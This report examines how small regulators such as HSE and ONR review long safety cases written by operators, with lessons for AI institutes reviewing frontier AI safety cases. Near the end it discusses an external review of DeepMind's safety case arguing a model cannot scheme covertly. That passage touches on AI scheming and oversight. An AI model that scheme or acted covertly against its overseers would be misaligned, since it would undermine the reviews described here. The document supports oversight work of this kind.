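# How Small Regulators Review Safety Cases Written by Operators, and What This Means for AI Institutes

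## Safety cases and the bodies that review them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that runs the system, called the operator, writes the case. In several hazardous industries a government body must judge the argument, often before the system may start operating. British oil platforms, nuclear sites and military aircraft all have safety cases, and researchers, governments and developers have more recently adopted the idea for advanced AI. The body that judges a case is usually much smaller than the organisation that wrote it and knows the system less well.

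*Safety cases*, the guidance that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issued to its inspectors in June 2026, divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion about safety that someone can verify, such as ONR's example that nuclear fuel will keep its radioactive products contained in normal operation and anticipated faults. An argument is the reasoning that links a claim to its evidence. Evidence consists of facts such as engineering calculations, test results, operating records and data on how reliably people perform a task.

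Suppose a company keeps propane in a tank that a pump refills every night. It claims that overfilling will never release gas. It argues that two independent sensors each shut the inlet valve when the tank is 85 per cent full, that the valve closes in ten seconds, and that the pump would need another six minutes to fill the remaining space. Its evidence is a year of monthly sensor tests, the valve maker's certificate and a calculation of the pumping rate. A reviewer could find all of this evidence correct and still ask whether both sensors share a power supply. If they do, one blown fuse disables both, and the claim fails.

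A real safety case contains many arguments of this kind. In a typical nuclear case, an overall safety report sits at the top, reports on individual facilities sit below it, and the analyses, experimental data and training records are at the bottom. In the offshore industry, the main document alone can be 800 to 1,000 pages long, according to *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), a critique by two safety consultants.

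The operator writes the safety case because it has the legal duty to run the system safely and its engineers know how the plant behaves, which parts have given trouble and what the night shift really does. A regulator that wrote the case would first have to get that knowledge from the operator, and would then be reviewing its own work. Operators do hire consultants to draft cases, but ONR holds that the operator remains legally responsible. In its 2026 guidance, ONR also expects operators to disclose where they have used AI to write or analyse a case.

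### Piper Alpha and the move from rules to goals

British offshore regulation took this form after the disaster on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform operated by Occidental Petroleum. On the night of 6 July 1988, workers tried to restart a pump that had been down for maintenance, not knowing that a safety valve was missing from its relief line. Condensate, a flammable liquid that separates out of natural gas, leaked and exploded. The fires spread, and 167 men died. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who chaired the public inquiry, traced the leak to a poor handover between shifts and a breakdown in the permit system that should have kept one job from endangering another, according to a report in the *Oil & Gas Journal* (Vielvoye, 1990).

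Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991) describes the regime until then as uniform rules for all installations, enforced by inspectors. Rules about hardware do little to prevent a failed handover. Cullen also objected that many of the rules were outdated by technology, imposed solutions where they should have set objectives, and encouraged companies to put compliance ahead of safety. His report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations, chiefly that every operator should submit a safety case for each installation. Hansard (1990), the record of Parliament, records that the energy secretary accepted the report on the day it was published and told the Commons that no new installation should begin operating until the regulator had accepted its case.

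Lawyers and regulators call the older approach prescriptive and the newer one goal-setting. The industry had expected Cullen to prescribe isolation valves on the seabed, which would cut off the gas feeding a platform fire. He imposed no immediate requirement. Each operator would instead have to show that it had made adequate provision against the hazards from its pipelines, by whatever means suited the platform. Goal-setting gives operators this freedom but makes the reviewer's job harder. An inspector can enforce a prescriptive rule by checking that the valve is there, but deciding whether an operator's provision is adequate for its platform takes engineering judgement about fires that have not happened.

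The move away from detailed rules was never complete. Cullen wanted to keep them in some areas, and the government had already required platforms to have emergency shutdown valves. Thompson and Taylor count 17 regulations in the original 1992 offshore safety case law and 41 in the 2015 version, and argue that safety cases have become more of a box-ticking exercise as a result.

Cullen had meant the case mainly for the company. *One Company's Experience of Formal Safety Assessment* (Wendes, 1992), an account by a BP engineer, quotes the inquiry report: the company should first assure itself that its operations are safe, and "only secondarily is it a matter of demonstrating this to the regulatory body". BP found this order of priority hard to keep. Its engineers spent part of their effort working out what the regulator would want, and that shaped their methods.

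It is hard to say how much the regime has improved safety. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reported evidence of a substantial reduction in risk, but the regulator was assessing its own regime. In the part of the study done by outside researchers, nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other twelve gave most of the credit to Cullen's report. It is probably impossible to separate the effect of the law from the shock of the accident.

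### Three British arrangements for review

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety, took over responsibility for offshore safety in April 1991 and set up a new division to handle it. HSE now shares the work with OPRED, the government's environmental regulator for offshore oil and gas. HSE's *Safety Cases*, its online guide for the industry, calls the partnership the Offshore Major Accident Regulator. Specialists in fields from corrosion to diving each assess the parts of a case that concern them.

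ONR regulates nuclear sites through conditions attached to each site's licence. One condition requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, another requires arrangements for producing cases, and a third requires periodic review. ONR can also examine a reactor design before anyone is licensed to build it. ONR does not prescribe a format for safety cases, and it tells inspectors not to insist on one.

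Military aviation had no comparable outside regulator. Before 2010 the Ministry of Defence both operated the aircraft and approved their airworthiness, while contractors wrote the safety cases. The patrol aircraft Nimrod XV230 was lost in 2006, and an independent review severely criticised its safety case. In response, the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. The authority is separate from the teams that manage and fly the aircraft, but it is still part of the ministry.

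### What the reviewer has to decide

Safety law in Britain requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Specialists more often say ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", and HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* treats the two phrases as interchangeable outside formal legal drafting. The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment in which Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only by showing that the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice.

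This tilts the calculation towards safety. Suppose a fire wall would cost £3 million and avert harm worth £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Under ALARP the operator would probably have to build it, because a cost 1.5 times the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate. Asquith gave no figure for when disproportion becomes gross, so every close case requires judgement.

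Barrell (1992), then head of HSE's offshore division, emphasised in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that the burden of proof lies with the operator. But to judge whether the operator has done everything reasonably practicable, the reviewer still needs some idea of what else it could have done, including options the safety case doesn't mention. Reviewers therefore rely heavily on relevant good practice, meaning measures that regulators or courts have already judged to meet the legal duty.

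The wording of the offshore requirement has since changed. HSE's *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, published in 2006, states that the 2005 regulations no longer require the case to demonstrate that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), but require it to show compliance with the relevant health and safety law. HSE maintained that the standard had not fallen, since that law contains the ALARP duty.

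Acceptance is the regulator's formal decision that lets an operator proceed on the basis of its safety case. In the 1980s, onshore chemical plants only had to supply information about their hazards. The offshore law also required acceptance, and Barrell defended this requirement against critics. He argued that it would be inconsistent to require operators to demonstrate safety and then refuse to say whether they had succeeded. He added that offshore workers deserved the extra assurance because they were isolated and close to the hazard. From 30 November 1995, it was unlawful to run an installation in British waters without an accepted case.

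According to Thompson and Taylor, acceptance of an offshore safety case lasts for the life of the installation, and once the regulator has accepted a case, it can comment only on material changes or on the operator's failure to follow the case. ONR spreads its decisions out more. It may set hold points before stages such as construction, and it normally expects the operator to review the whole case at least every ten years.

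Assessment, the work that leads to acceptance, examines the submitted case, while inspection examines the installation. Under the policy of NOPSEMA, Australia's offshore regulator, the lead assessor judges the case on what the operator has submitted and any further written information the regulator requests. A case can therefore pass assessment and still misdescribe the plant. ONR warns its inspectors that a case may not match the real facility because builders departed from the design, equipment has aged, or the people who wrote it did not know the site. Cullen, who had found the old platform inspections superficial, wanted inspection to continue under the new regime, with the operator auditing its own safety management and the regulator selectively reviewing those audits.

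### Knowledge, resources and incentives

Three things make the review difficult. The first is the knowledge gap, which is what the operator knows about its system and the reviewer does not. Thompson and Taylor list twelve kinds of information that a specialist might want about how one platform is protected against excess pressure, from the original hazard studies to the calculated size of a relief valve's opening. The operator can look up all twelve, but the reviewer sees only those the operator put in the case and may not know enough to ask for the others.

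The resource gap is the difference in staff, time and money between operator and reviewer. In 1991 BP had about 30 people working full time in a central team on its response to Cullen. About ten more worked on safety cases at the installations, and outside consultants helped. Wendes put BP's costs for 1990 and 1991 at several million pounds. Reviewing a safety case takes less work than writing one, so a reviewer does not need to match these resources. But some results take almost as much work to check as to produce. BP's detailed models of fire and blast cost about ten times as much as its first round of studies, and a reviewer who doubts such a model may have to commission another. Closing one gap does not necessarily close the other. If the operator discloses more, the reviewer has more to read, and a regulator that doubles its staff still employs people who have never run the plant.

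Operators also have an incentive to overstate how safe their platforms are. An operator cannot run its platform until the regulator accepts its safety case, and a late redesign is expensive. BP had to commit money to physical improvements before it submitted its cases in order to meet the deadline for them, so by the time a regulator raised a doubt, the company already had a reason to defend its choice. The Nimrod review, which ONR reproduces in part for its inspectors, found that poor safety cases tend to give the answer the customer or designer wants. An operator also has reasons to want the truth, since it loses a great deal in a major accident. But its managers have schedules and budgets to meet, and a small overstatement that eases approval is hard to detect from outside. If operators and regulators had the same incentives, the knowledge gap between them would matter much less, because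 the reviewer could ask the operator and trust the answer.

AI developers now write similar documents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the developer of a highly capable general-purpose model should argue that it is safe enough to deploy in a given way, and that the model should be presumed unsafe until shown otherwise. The paper's example case sets a target of less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 or more people, and argues that the model is incapable of causing serious harm even if it tried. The nearest common equivalent in practice is the risk report, a developer's reasoned account of the dangers of its models. Its readers include the developer's own staff and directors, AI institutes (government bodies that test or assess advanced models, such as the UK AI Security Institute), and contracted assessors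 and non-profits, some of which have published reviews. In Britain, none of these readers has the offshore regulator's power to stop a system from operating by withholding acceptance. *Safety cases for frontier AI* named the ability to review safety cases effectively as one of the main things that developers and regulators still had to build.

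## Staff, hours and workload on the reviewing side

BP had about 40 people working on its own safety cases while the regulator that would have to judge every company's cases was still hiring. According to Barrell, HSE's offshore division opened in April 1991 with about 100 staff. A year later it had 226, of whom 108 were inspectors, and it aimed to reach about 400 by April 1994. The government promised to raise the budget for this work from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95.

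Even the larger budget was small compared with what the operators were spending. Shell had 29 safety cases to write, more than any other company. The head of its Cullen team put the cost at £1 million to £1.5 million each, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* (1994). At that rate, Shell alone would have spent £29 million to £44 million on writing them, roughly what the government planned to spend on the whole offshore regulator in 1994/95.

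### The first wave of offshore cases

Operators had to submit a case for every existing installation by 30 November 1993, and HSE received 216. It then had two years to assess them, and the installations could keep operating during that time. HSE first checked that each case contained enough information to assess. Specialists then examined their own topics under a case manager, who recommended acceptance or rejection to senior managers.

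If the 108 inspectors the division had in April 1992 had done nothing but review safety cases for two years, they could have spent roughly one inspector-year on each. The division was still recruiting, which raises that limit, but its inspectors also had to visit platforms and investigate accidents, so the actual time per case was probably much lower.

To reuse its early work, HSE agreed with the industry on 61 priority cases, called exemplars, so that every operator would have at least one case assessed early. The list had grown to 64 by August 1994, when *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators* (Hudson, 1994) described the programme from inside HSE. After each exemplar, the operator was supposed to apply the lessons to its remaining cases before HSE assessed those in detail. This saved the most effort on mobile drilling rigs, because many of them were very similar.

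HSE wasted some of its reviewing time. Hudson admitted that it had been "overassessing" and that its specialists sometimes duplicated each other's work. They had also put too many minor matters into formal written queries, which produced a mass of paperwork and some confusion. HSE switched to raising points by telephone, letter or meeting first, and sent a formal query only if that failed. Operators also added to the workload. Barrell told the Oil & Gas Journal that many cases arrived with clerical errors, and some had whole sections missing or in the wrong order.

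By the end of March 1995, HSE had finished assessing 92 safety cases, short of the 118 it had planned, and had accepted 89 of them. *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996) reports that HSE had accepted 225 cases by the deadline eight months later and refused none. HSE therefore accepted about 17 cases a month in those last eight months, compared with fewer than six a month in the sixteen months before.

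The acceleration had innocent causes, as many of the unfinished cases were waiting on one or two technical topics, and both sides had learned from the exemplars what an acceptable case looked like. But HSE also faced a deadline after which any platform without an accepted case would have to stop producing. Baily, who worked on the programme at HSE, wrote that operators could not complete every necessary improvement in time, so HSE accepted many cases on the strength of a continuing improvement programme. Some of these programmes covered the analysis as well as the hardware, which meant that HSE accepted arguments the operators still had to finish. This may have been sensible, given that the alternative was to shut down platforms that were getting safer, but it shows how a shortage of time can change what acceptance means.

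The first wave also produced some evidence about what assessment achieves. By March 1995 HSE had issued 588 formal notes on matters that would or might prevent acceptance. In the limited number of cases for which it analysed the operators' responses, about 10 per cent of the notes had led to tangible safety improvements, meaning engineering changes or significant changes to management systems. Another 45 per cent led the operator to clarify its argument, and the remaining 45 per cent ended when it supplied more information.

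A few of the changes were large, and they cost operators between about £10,000 and £8 million each. The owner of one drilling rig withdrew its case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain after HSE objected that it had not shown the risks to be tolerable. HSE also argued that operators did more thorough work because they knew a regulator would examine it, and that this indirect effect might be larger than the direct one. This is plausible but very hard to measure, and HSE did not estimate the effect's size.

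### Why the 2005 regulations moved effort to inspection

HSE's workload remained heavy after the first wave. Baily reports that HSE accepted another 42 submissions in the six months after the deadline and had 31 more under assessment. The 1992 regulations also required operators to resubmit each case every three years. With 225 installations, this meant about 75 resubmissions a year, on top of cases for new platforms, major modifications and abandonments.

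The 1992 regulations required a separate safety case for the design of a new platform. HSE complained in 1995 that some of these had arrived too late in the project for its comments to have much effect. This was partly because of the level of detail in the cases. Detail emerges as a project develops, so an operator that wanted to submit a detailed case almost had to submit it late.

The 2005 regulations replaced this cycle with a single case for the life of the installation. The operator has to review it thoroughly every five years and send HSE any material change for acceptance. A notification at an earlier stage replaced the design case. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) estimated that the operator of a production platform with a 25-year life might have submitted 16 cases under the old rules and would submit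 six under the new ones. The ten cases no longer required are six three-yearly updates, the design case, and three cases for periods when a drilling rig worked alongside the platform.

The government said it aimed to move "a significant proportion of resources" from assessing documents to inspection and verification. An assessor may learn little from reading the fourth edition of the same case, but an inspector on the platform can check whether the crew does what the case describes. The 2020 review warned of a culture of "paper safety" developing at the expense of actual safety.

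The review did not say how much staff time moved to inspection, but HSE's charging guide allows a rough estimate. According to the guide, a typical offshore inspection takes 30 person-days and assessing a new drilling rig's safety case takes 38. If each of the ten avoided submissions would have taken 38 person-days, HSE saved 380 per platform over 25 years, enough for about 13 inspections, or one every two years. This estimate is probably too high, since an update should take less time to assess than a new case. The gain is still worthwhile, because HSE inspects an installation between zero and two times a year.

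The review concluded that the 2005 regulations had met all their objectives, but the evidence was thin, so I would be cautious about that conclusion.

By 2020 later regulations had replaced the 2005 ones everywhere except in inland waters such as estuaries, where nobody was drilling, so HSE chose a "light touch" review. It compared the number of submissions under the two sets of rules and surveyed operators, safety representatives and its own inspectors. Of the 21 operators' staff who answered the main question, 20 agreed that a safety case is the most effective way to control major accident hazards, as did 13 of 14 inspectors. The one operator who disagreed gave more credit to the whole safety management system than to a "safety case that few people read". The question was about safety cases in general, so the answers are little evidence of whether moving staff from documents to platforms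 made anyone safer.

Part of the shift may also come from how HSE classifies the work. Under its charging rules, HSE counts work on the operators' five-yearly reviews and on most notifications as inspection, although much of it is presumably reading documents at a desk.

### Hours, fees and staff today

Operators now pay for the time HSE spends on them. In February 1992 the government declined to charge oil companies for inspectors because it thought a fair and workable system would be difficult to devise (Hansard, 1992). HSE began charging for the assessment of offshore cases in October 1999, according to Process Engineering's *HSE set to charge oil and offshore industry for safety work* (2000). The hourly rate rose from £322 to £332 on 1 April 2026, the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reported. The rate is far more than an inspector earns because it also covers managers,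 offices, training and research.

HSE's *Cost recovery for offshore activities* (2024) gives five examples of how long an assessment took. The last column below shows those hours multiplied by the 2026 rate.

| Installation | Person-days | Hours | Cost at £332 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating production and storage vessel of a novel design | 150 | 1,110 | £369,000 |
| Floating production unit fed by subsea wells | 110 | 814 | £270,000 |
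| Two linked platforms, about 80 people on board | 85 | 629 | £209,000 |
| Deep-water drilling rig | 38 | 281 | £93,000 |
| Gas platform, normally unattended | 18 | 133 | £44,000 |

HSE's *Cost recovery for offshore activities* (2015) lists the same five examples with the same hours, so they are at least that old and are a better guide to relative effort than to current workload. Novelty seems to matter more than the number of people at risk, since the vessel at the top of the table has accommodation for 47 and the linked platforms carry about 80.

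In the early 1990s, operators spoke of "thousands" of hours to write a safety case. If that means 5,000, the operator of the two linked platforms would have spent about eight hours on its case for every hour HSE spent reviewing it. The gap is smaller than the relative size of the organisations might suggest, but the ratio compares only their time, not their knowledge of the plant.

HSE charges by the hour and warns that its effort depends on the quality of the case, so an operator that submits a muddled one pays for the extra time. But HSE still needs enough staff to do the work. According to its recruitment advertisement *Offshore Inspection Management Team Inspector (Band 3 / SEO)*, HSE's Energy Division employs around 140 engineers and scientists. They cover pipelines, mines, diving and renewable energy as well as offshore oil and gas, where 72 operators and owners moved to the current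 regulations after 2015. The advertised post paid between £73,335 and £77,003.

HSE had 899 full-time-equivalent inspectors across all industries in October 2025, including trainees and managers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Health and Safety Executive* (2025). It is still recovering from a hiring freeze about a decade ago. British Safety Council's *HSE tells MPs it has been under considerable financial pressure* reports HSE's chief executive explaining that experienced inspectors have had to spend time training new ones. She also said HSE had moved resources towards major hazard sites as budgets tightened. Offshore review has therefore had some protection from the tighter budgets, leaving fewer resources for inspections elsewhere.

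HSE measures its performance on assessment by timeliness. It reported that in the first quarter of 2025–26 it completed 46 of the 52 assessments due for onshore chemical sites, offshore installations and gas networks, or 88 per cent against a target of 75 per cent. This measure does not show how thorough the assessments were. HSE notes in its charging guide that investigations and enforcement can seriously disrupt its normal programme. A bad accident on one platform may therefore take specialists away from assessing the safety cases of others.

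### Could a thinly staffed regulator run such a regime?

After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, some Americans proposed that the United States adopt safety cases offshore. Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, argued against this in *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011). One of her main objections was that the US regulator, with about 55 inspectors for some 3,500 facilities, had too few staff to run a system that depends on expert review of long, individual arguments.

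The staffing figures support her argument. Britain began its regime with about two installations per inspector, compared with about 64 in the United States. This comparison exaggerates the difference because many American facilities were small. But even if each of the roughly 3,500 American safety cases had taken only the 18 days that HSE spent on one for an unattended gas platform, reviewing them all would have taken 63,000 days. All 55 inspectors, working 220 days a year and doing no inspections, would have needed more than five years.

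Defenders of safety cases reply that the operator does most of the work, because it carries the burden of proof, and that the regulator need not repeat the analysis. If they are right, a safety case regime should need fewer officials than a system in which inspectors check each valve against a rule.

The reply is right that the law places the burden of proof on operators, but someone must still be able to tell when an operator has failed to meet it. Britain put the burden on operators and still more than doubled its offshore staff in a year. Fees could pay for more American inspectors, but a regulator cannot quickly find hundreds of engineers who understand explosions and drilling, particularly when the industry wants to hire the same people. Steinzor's objection is weaker if a country phases the regime in, starting with the most dangerous installations.

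### When the reviewer holds up the project

The effect of a reviewer shortage depends on whether the operator can work while it waits. Existing North Sea platforms could operate throughout the two-year transition, so a slow assessment in 1994 cost the operator little. For a new project that needs approval before work can start, every week of delay costs money.

Britain's Building Safety Regulator is an example of the second situation. Parliament created it after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, which killed 72 people, and developers of tall residential buildings in England need its approval before they start construction. HSE set it up, and the *Health and Safety Executive Annual Report and Accounts 2024 to 2025* describes this work as "a huge amount of effort from everyone in HSE". The law allows 12 weeks for a decision on a new building, but in 2025 many developers waited more than twice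 as long. The regulator was short of specialists, and many applications lacked information it needed.

Delays of this kind put political pressure on the reviewer, usually to decide faster. More staff would help, but they take years to train. A quicker remedy is to examine less material, which is hard for outsiders to notice until something goes wrong.

### Leaner nuclear regulation

ONR now faces similar pressure. The government wants new reactors, and several companies want ONR to assess their designs. The assessment has up to three steps. The second examines the fundamentals of a design, and the third examines the design in detail. During 2025/26 ONR finished the second step for two small reactors, GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300 and Holtec's SMR-300, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026). It also held early discussions with other companies, including six workshops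 in two months with the reactor developer X-energy.

A full assessment of a single reactor design can take nearly five years, before any decision about a particular site. ONR began assessing the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor in 2022 and expected the third step to continue throughout 2026/27. ONR also oversees ageing power stations, the clean-up at Sellafield and defence sites such as Devonport dockyard. Problems at any of these can require more of its attention, as happened in 2025/26 when safety indicators worsened at the Hartlepool power station.

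Despite this workload, ONR does not expect to grow much. UK Parliament's *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2026), a July 2026 ministerial answer, reports ONR's assessment that it can deliver its new strategy over two years "broadly within existing workforce capacity levels". Operators pay for most of ONR's work through charges, and ONR is reviewing that funding system. If the number of designs rises but staffing does not, ONR must spend less time on each matter or rely more on others' work.

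ONR shares reactor assessments with the American and Canadian regulators, which reduces duplication but makes it more dependent on their judgement. At 12 former Magnox power stations, where industrial accidents are now a greater danger than nuclear ones, it has narrowed its attention to the licence conditions that matter most during decommissioning. This seems a sensible use of scarce inspectors.

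The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, a government-commissioned review, went further in this direction in 2025. It recommended a lead regulator for nuclear projects, as a first step towards a single commission for nuclear regulation. It also called for simpler safety cases and a change of culture among those who write and judge them. ONR has since secured commitments from senior operators to simplify the structure of their cases. In response to the Taskforce's feedback, ONR also conceded that it had to do more to focus its work on the largest risks.

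ONR has revised its Safety Assessment Principles, the standards that its inspectors use to judge a safety case. It aims to focus the principles on safety outcomes, match current international standards and remove unnecessary complexity. By July 2026 ONR had finished the revision but had not yet consulted the public, because it was waiting for a government panel to report on what level of risk is tolerable.

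Simpler safety cases could help a small regulator a good deal. Shell's first safety cases ran to 300 or 400 pages, less than half the length that Thompson and Taylor reported in 2018, and nobody has shown that the longer documents made platforms safer. But an operator may cut awkward details along with the padding, and a reviewer with less time is less likely to notice that they are gone.

In July 2026 the government announced that sponsorship of ONR would move from the Department for Work and Pensions to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which also promotes new nuclear power. After Piper Alpha, ministers did the opposite and moved offshore safety out of the energy department. ONR keeps its legal independence, so the transfer need not affect any decision. But a regulator with too few staff to meet every deadline has to choose which work to delay, and ONR's new sponsor has an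 interest in that choice.

### Language models on both sides

Regulators have begun to use language models, mostly for office work and for their own documents. ONR gave all its staff Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025/26. From September 2025 to March 2026 it also ran trials of AI in regulatory work, in a secure test environment, to assess the benefits and risks before deciding on wider use. In a separate project, it used AI to help simplify its technical guides for inspection and assessment, cutting their length by an average of 36 per cent. This figure cannot show whether inspectors now make better or faster decisions, or whether the cuts removed anything they needed.

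HSE has moved more cautiously. According to its board minutes, it was launching guidance on Copilot in January 2026, after consulting staff and trade unions. The minutes also record that inspectors were alert to operators' use of AI, and that the law already requires operators to manage any risks it creates. They contain no separate rule for safety cases.

Models let people write safety cases with less effort. That could worsen a fault that Hudson found in the first wave of cases, when different people and consultants wrote different sections and nobody connected the hazards to the measures meant to control them. A model can produce a fluent section on fire protection that conflicts with the assumptions in the section on ventilation. A reviewer could use a similar model to search for such contradictions, and this may be one of its better uses, since a specialist can check each one against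 the text. Relying on a model's summary is riskier, because the reviewer would not see what the summary had left out.

Hourly fees give operators some reason to keep safety cases short. If a model adds 200 pages to a case and HSE spends 40 hours reading them, the operator owes another £13,280. But a company with a platform waiting to start production may find that cheaper than having an engineer cut the pages.

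## Expertise: what the reviewer knows and does not know

HSE can bill an operator for another week of reading, but the extra time helps little if nobody on the team knows how gas compressors fail. The operator knows its own plant better than the regulator does, so the regulator's main advantage is its experience of many plants.

### What only the operator knows

Design detail is the easiest part of an operator's knowledge to hand over, because most of it is written down. A reviewer can ask for the calculated opening of a relief valve, provided they know that such a calculation should exist.

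Operating experience is harder to transfer. In the ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001, seven European teams of risk analysts, including one from HSE, separately studied the same ammonia store. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that the teams received the same plant documents, visited the site once and could put questions to the staff, but still made different assumptions about how the plant ran. Their figures for ammonia ships unloaded ranged from five to eight a year, and for lorries from 10 to 20.

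Two of the teams agreed that one distribution pipe was 200 metres long. The first assumed that the pipe was in use all year and expected about six ruptures in 100,000 years. The second assumed five hours of use a year and expected about three in 100 million years. The hours of use explain almost all of this difference, and a shift supervisor could probably have told them the correct figure in a minute.

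Some of what operators know is not written down. Technicians learn, for example, that a valve sticks in cold weather, or that the night shift ignores an alarm because it sounds so often. A safety case may omit such things unintentionally. Dallas (2022), in *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment*, ONR's guide for its own inspectors, points out that operators write their submissions for their own organisation and not for the regulator. They can therefore take for granted what everyone on site knows. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automating the review of safety cases, similarly notes that writers may assume reviewers know the system as well as its developers do, and that reviewers may have to piece the argument together from the documents.

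The people who wrote a case also know which parts of it they trust least, such as a test they ran only once or an estimate they settled on because of a deadline. This would be very useful to a reviewer with little time, but the operator has good reason not to volunteer it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking for it outright. It was written by outside reviewers of a case by the AI developer Google DeepMind, who think a developer should at least state which parts of its case it considers weakest. Ideally the reviewers would form their own view first, so that the answer does not steer them. If the operator then leaves out a weakness that they found easily, the reviewers learn that the operator either missed the problem or preferred not to mention it.

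Dallas suggests another source of the same knowledge, the internal assurance team that many operators have to check their own work. Its members may already know where the problems are.

### What the regulator may know better

Dallas notes that operators do not always recognise their own shortfalls, because they may not know the latest standards or what other companies do. A regulator can compare different companies' safety cases. HSE read every company's offshore cases, while each company knew mainly its own.

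The advantage is greatest for rare failures. Suppose a type of valve fails dangerously once every 500 years of use. An operator with 20 of them will see one failure in 25 years and may reasonably blame bad luck. A regulator that receives reports from 100 such sites will hear of four a year and can look for a common cause.

A reviewer's knowledge of one plant does not transfer perfectly to another. Wilkinson, who spent ten years regulating the North Sea for HSE after Piper Alpha, observes in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that even production platforms that look alike usually differ in design and equipment. A lesson from one platform may be wrong for a neighbouring one, and the reviewer needs some knowledge of both to tell.

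Regulators are also further removed from the operator's budget and schedule. A project team that has worked on a design for three years may have stopped questioning its shared assumptions, and an outsider can question them more easily. Dallas admits that some budget and schedule pressure still reaches inspectors. They may let an operator's deadline affect which job they do first, but not how deeply they examine it.

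### Specialists and the gaps between them

No single inspector can judge a whole offshore case. HSE's *Safety Case Topic Specialist Assessment Templates and Guidance* lists 16 guides and templates for specialists, on topics including wells, pipelines, human factors and industrial hygiene.

Regulators generally need people who are already engineers or scientists. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, MIT engineering professor Nancy Leveson wrote that Norway's offshore regulator had about 100 staff doing compliance and audit work for 105 installations. All the staff had a master's degree or equivalent training, in fields such as drilling or structural engineering. Leveson doubted that such people would work for government wages in the United States. She also wrote that she could not do the job well herself and knew few people who could.

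Wilkinson thought that regulators in Britain and Australia had somewhat higher pay and status than American ones, at least in the past. They can still lose expertise, as his own career shows. After a decade at HSE, he led the development of Australia's new offshore regulator and then went to work for a fuel company.

Inspectors need more than a qualification in the right discipline. Before an assessment, ONR expects each inspector to consider whether they are "suitably qualified and experienced" for that particular piece of work, or need other advice. An expert on pressure vessels may be able to judge a vessel's welds but not the software that controls its pressure. ONR can hire contractors to fill a gap in expertise, but only its inspectors may make regulatory decisions.

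Self-assessment is a weak safeguard where an inspector knows too little about a subject to notice what they are missing. ONR also has colleagues review assessment reports, which should catch some of what the inspector misses, though a colleague from the same discipline may miss the same things. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases at the University of York, list an imbalance in skills between developers and assessors among the weaknesses that researchers have reported.

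When reviewers divide the work by discipline, they can miss problems that fall between disciplines. For example, a gas detector may be designed to close a valve when it senses a leak. The instrumentation specialist confirms that the detector sends its signal, and the mechanical specialist confirms that the valve closes when the signal arrives. Each assumes that the other has checked whether the detector and valve together are fast enough to stop the gas from reaching a hot engine. Dallas warns of this problem and tells inspectors to agree at the outset who will cover each boundary between disciplines. Without an agreement, they may also do the same work twice, as HSE's specialists sometimes did in the 1990s.

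The gap is more dangerous if the operator divided its work the same way, as in the disjointed early cases that Hudson described. If the regulator then gives each section to the matching specialist, the reviewers are most likely to neglect the same boundary that the operator neglected.

### Forming expectations before reading

A reader who starts on page one of a safety case tends to adopt its account of the problem. A careful reader can check 800 paragraphs, find each one correct, and never ask what is missing. Dallas calls this passive reading and describes an alternative.

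The inspector first settles why ONR needs the assessment and what it should cover. Then, having read little or none of the documentation, the inspector works out which legal requirements and relevant good practice a sound case for this plant should meet, and which topics it should address. Next, the inspector compares the operator's text with these expectations. Differences usually come from an assumption or boundary that the operator did not state, and the inspector tests whether it is valid. This may mean following a claim through several layers of references. As the inspector learns more about the plant, they revise their expectations and compare again.

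In the propane tank example from the beginning of this report, the owner argued that overfilling would never release gas. Before opening the case, a reviewer might list the ways any propane tank can release gas: overfilling, corrosion, a collision with a vehicle, a leaking pipe joint, and a nearby fire that heats the tank. If the case covers only the first four, the owner may have dealt with fire in a separate document, there may be nothing near the tank that could burn, or nobody may have thought of fire. The reviewer can find out by asking, but only a reviewer who expected the case to cover fire would know to ask.

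According to Dallas, omissions are often the most serious shortcomings in a case, and the text usually contains no trace of them. A competent reader may find a wrong calculation just by reading the case, but needs a separate list of what the case should contain to notice that a calculation is missing.

Barrett and colleagues worked in a similar way. Each of the six first read DeepMind's case alone and noted concerns, so that the group's first ideas would not crowd out others. The team also drew up its own list of ways in which the AI model could cause severe harm. DeepMind had argued that, to cause such harm, a model would need to be as good at acting covertly as the most skilled humans. The reviewers looked for a case of severe harm that had required no secrecy and found the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which affected 8.5 million Windows machines. The example casts doubt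 on a premise that a reader could easily have accepted as common sense, though it does not show that DeepMind's model was dangerous.

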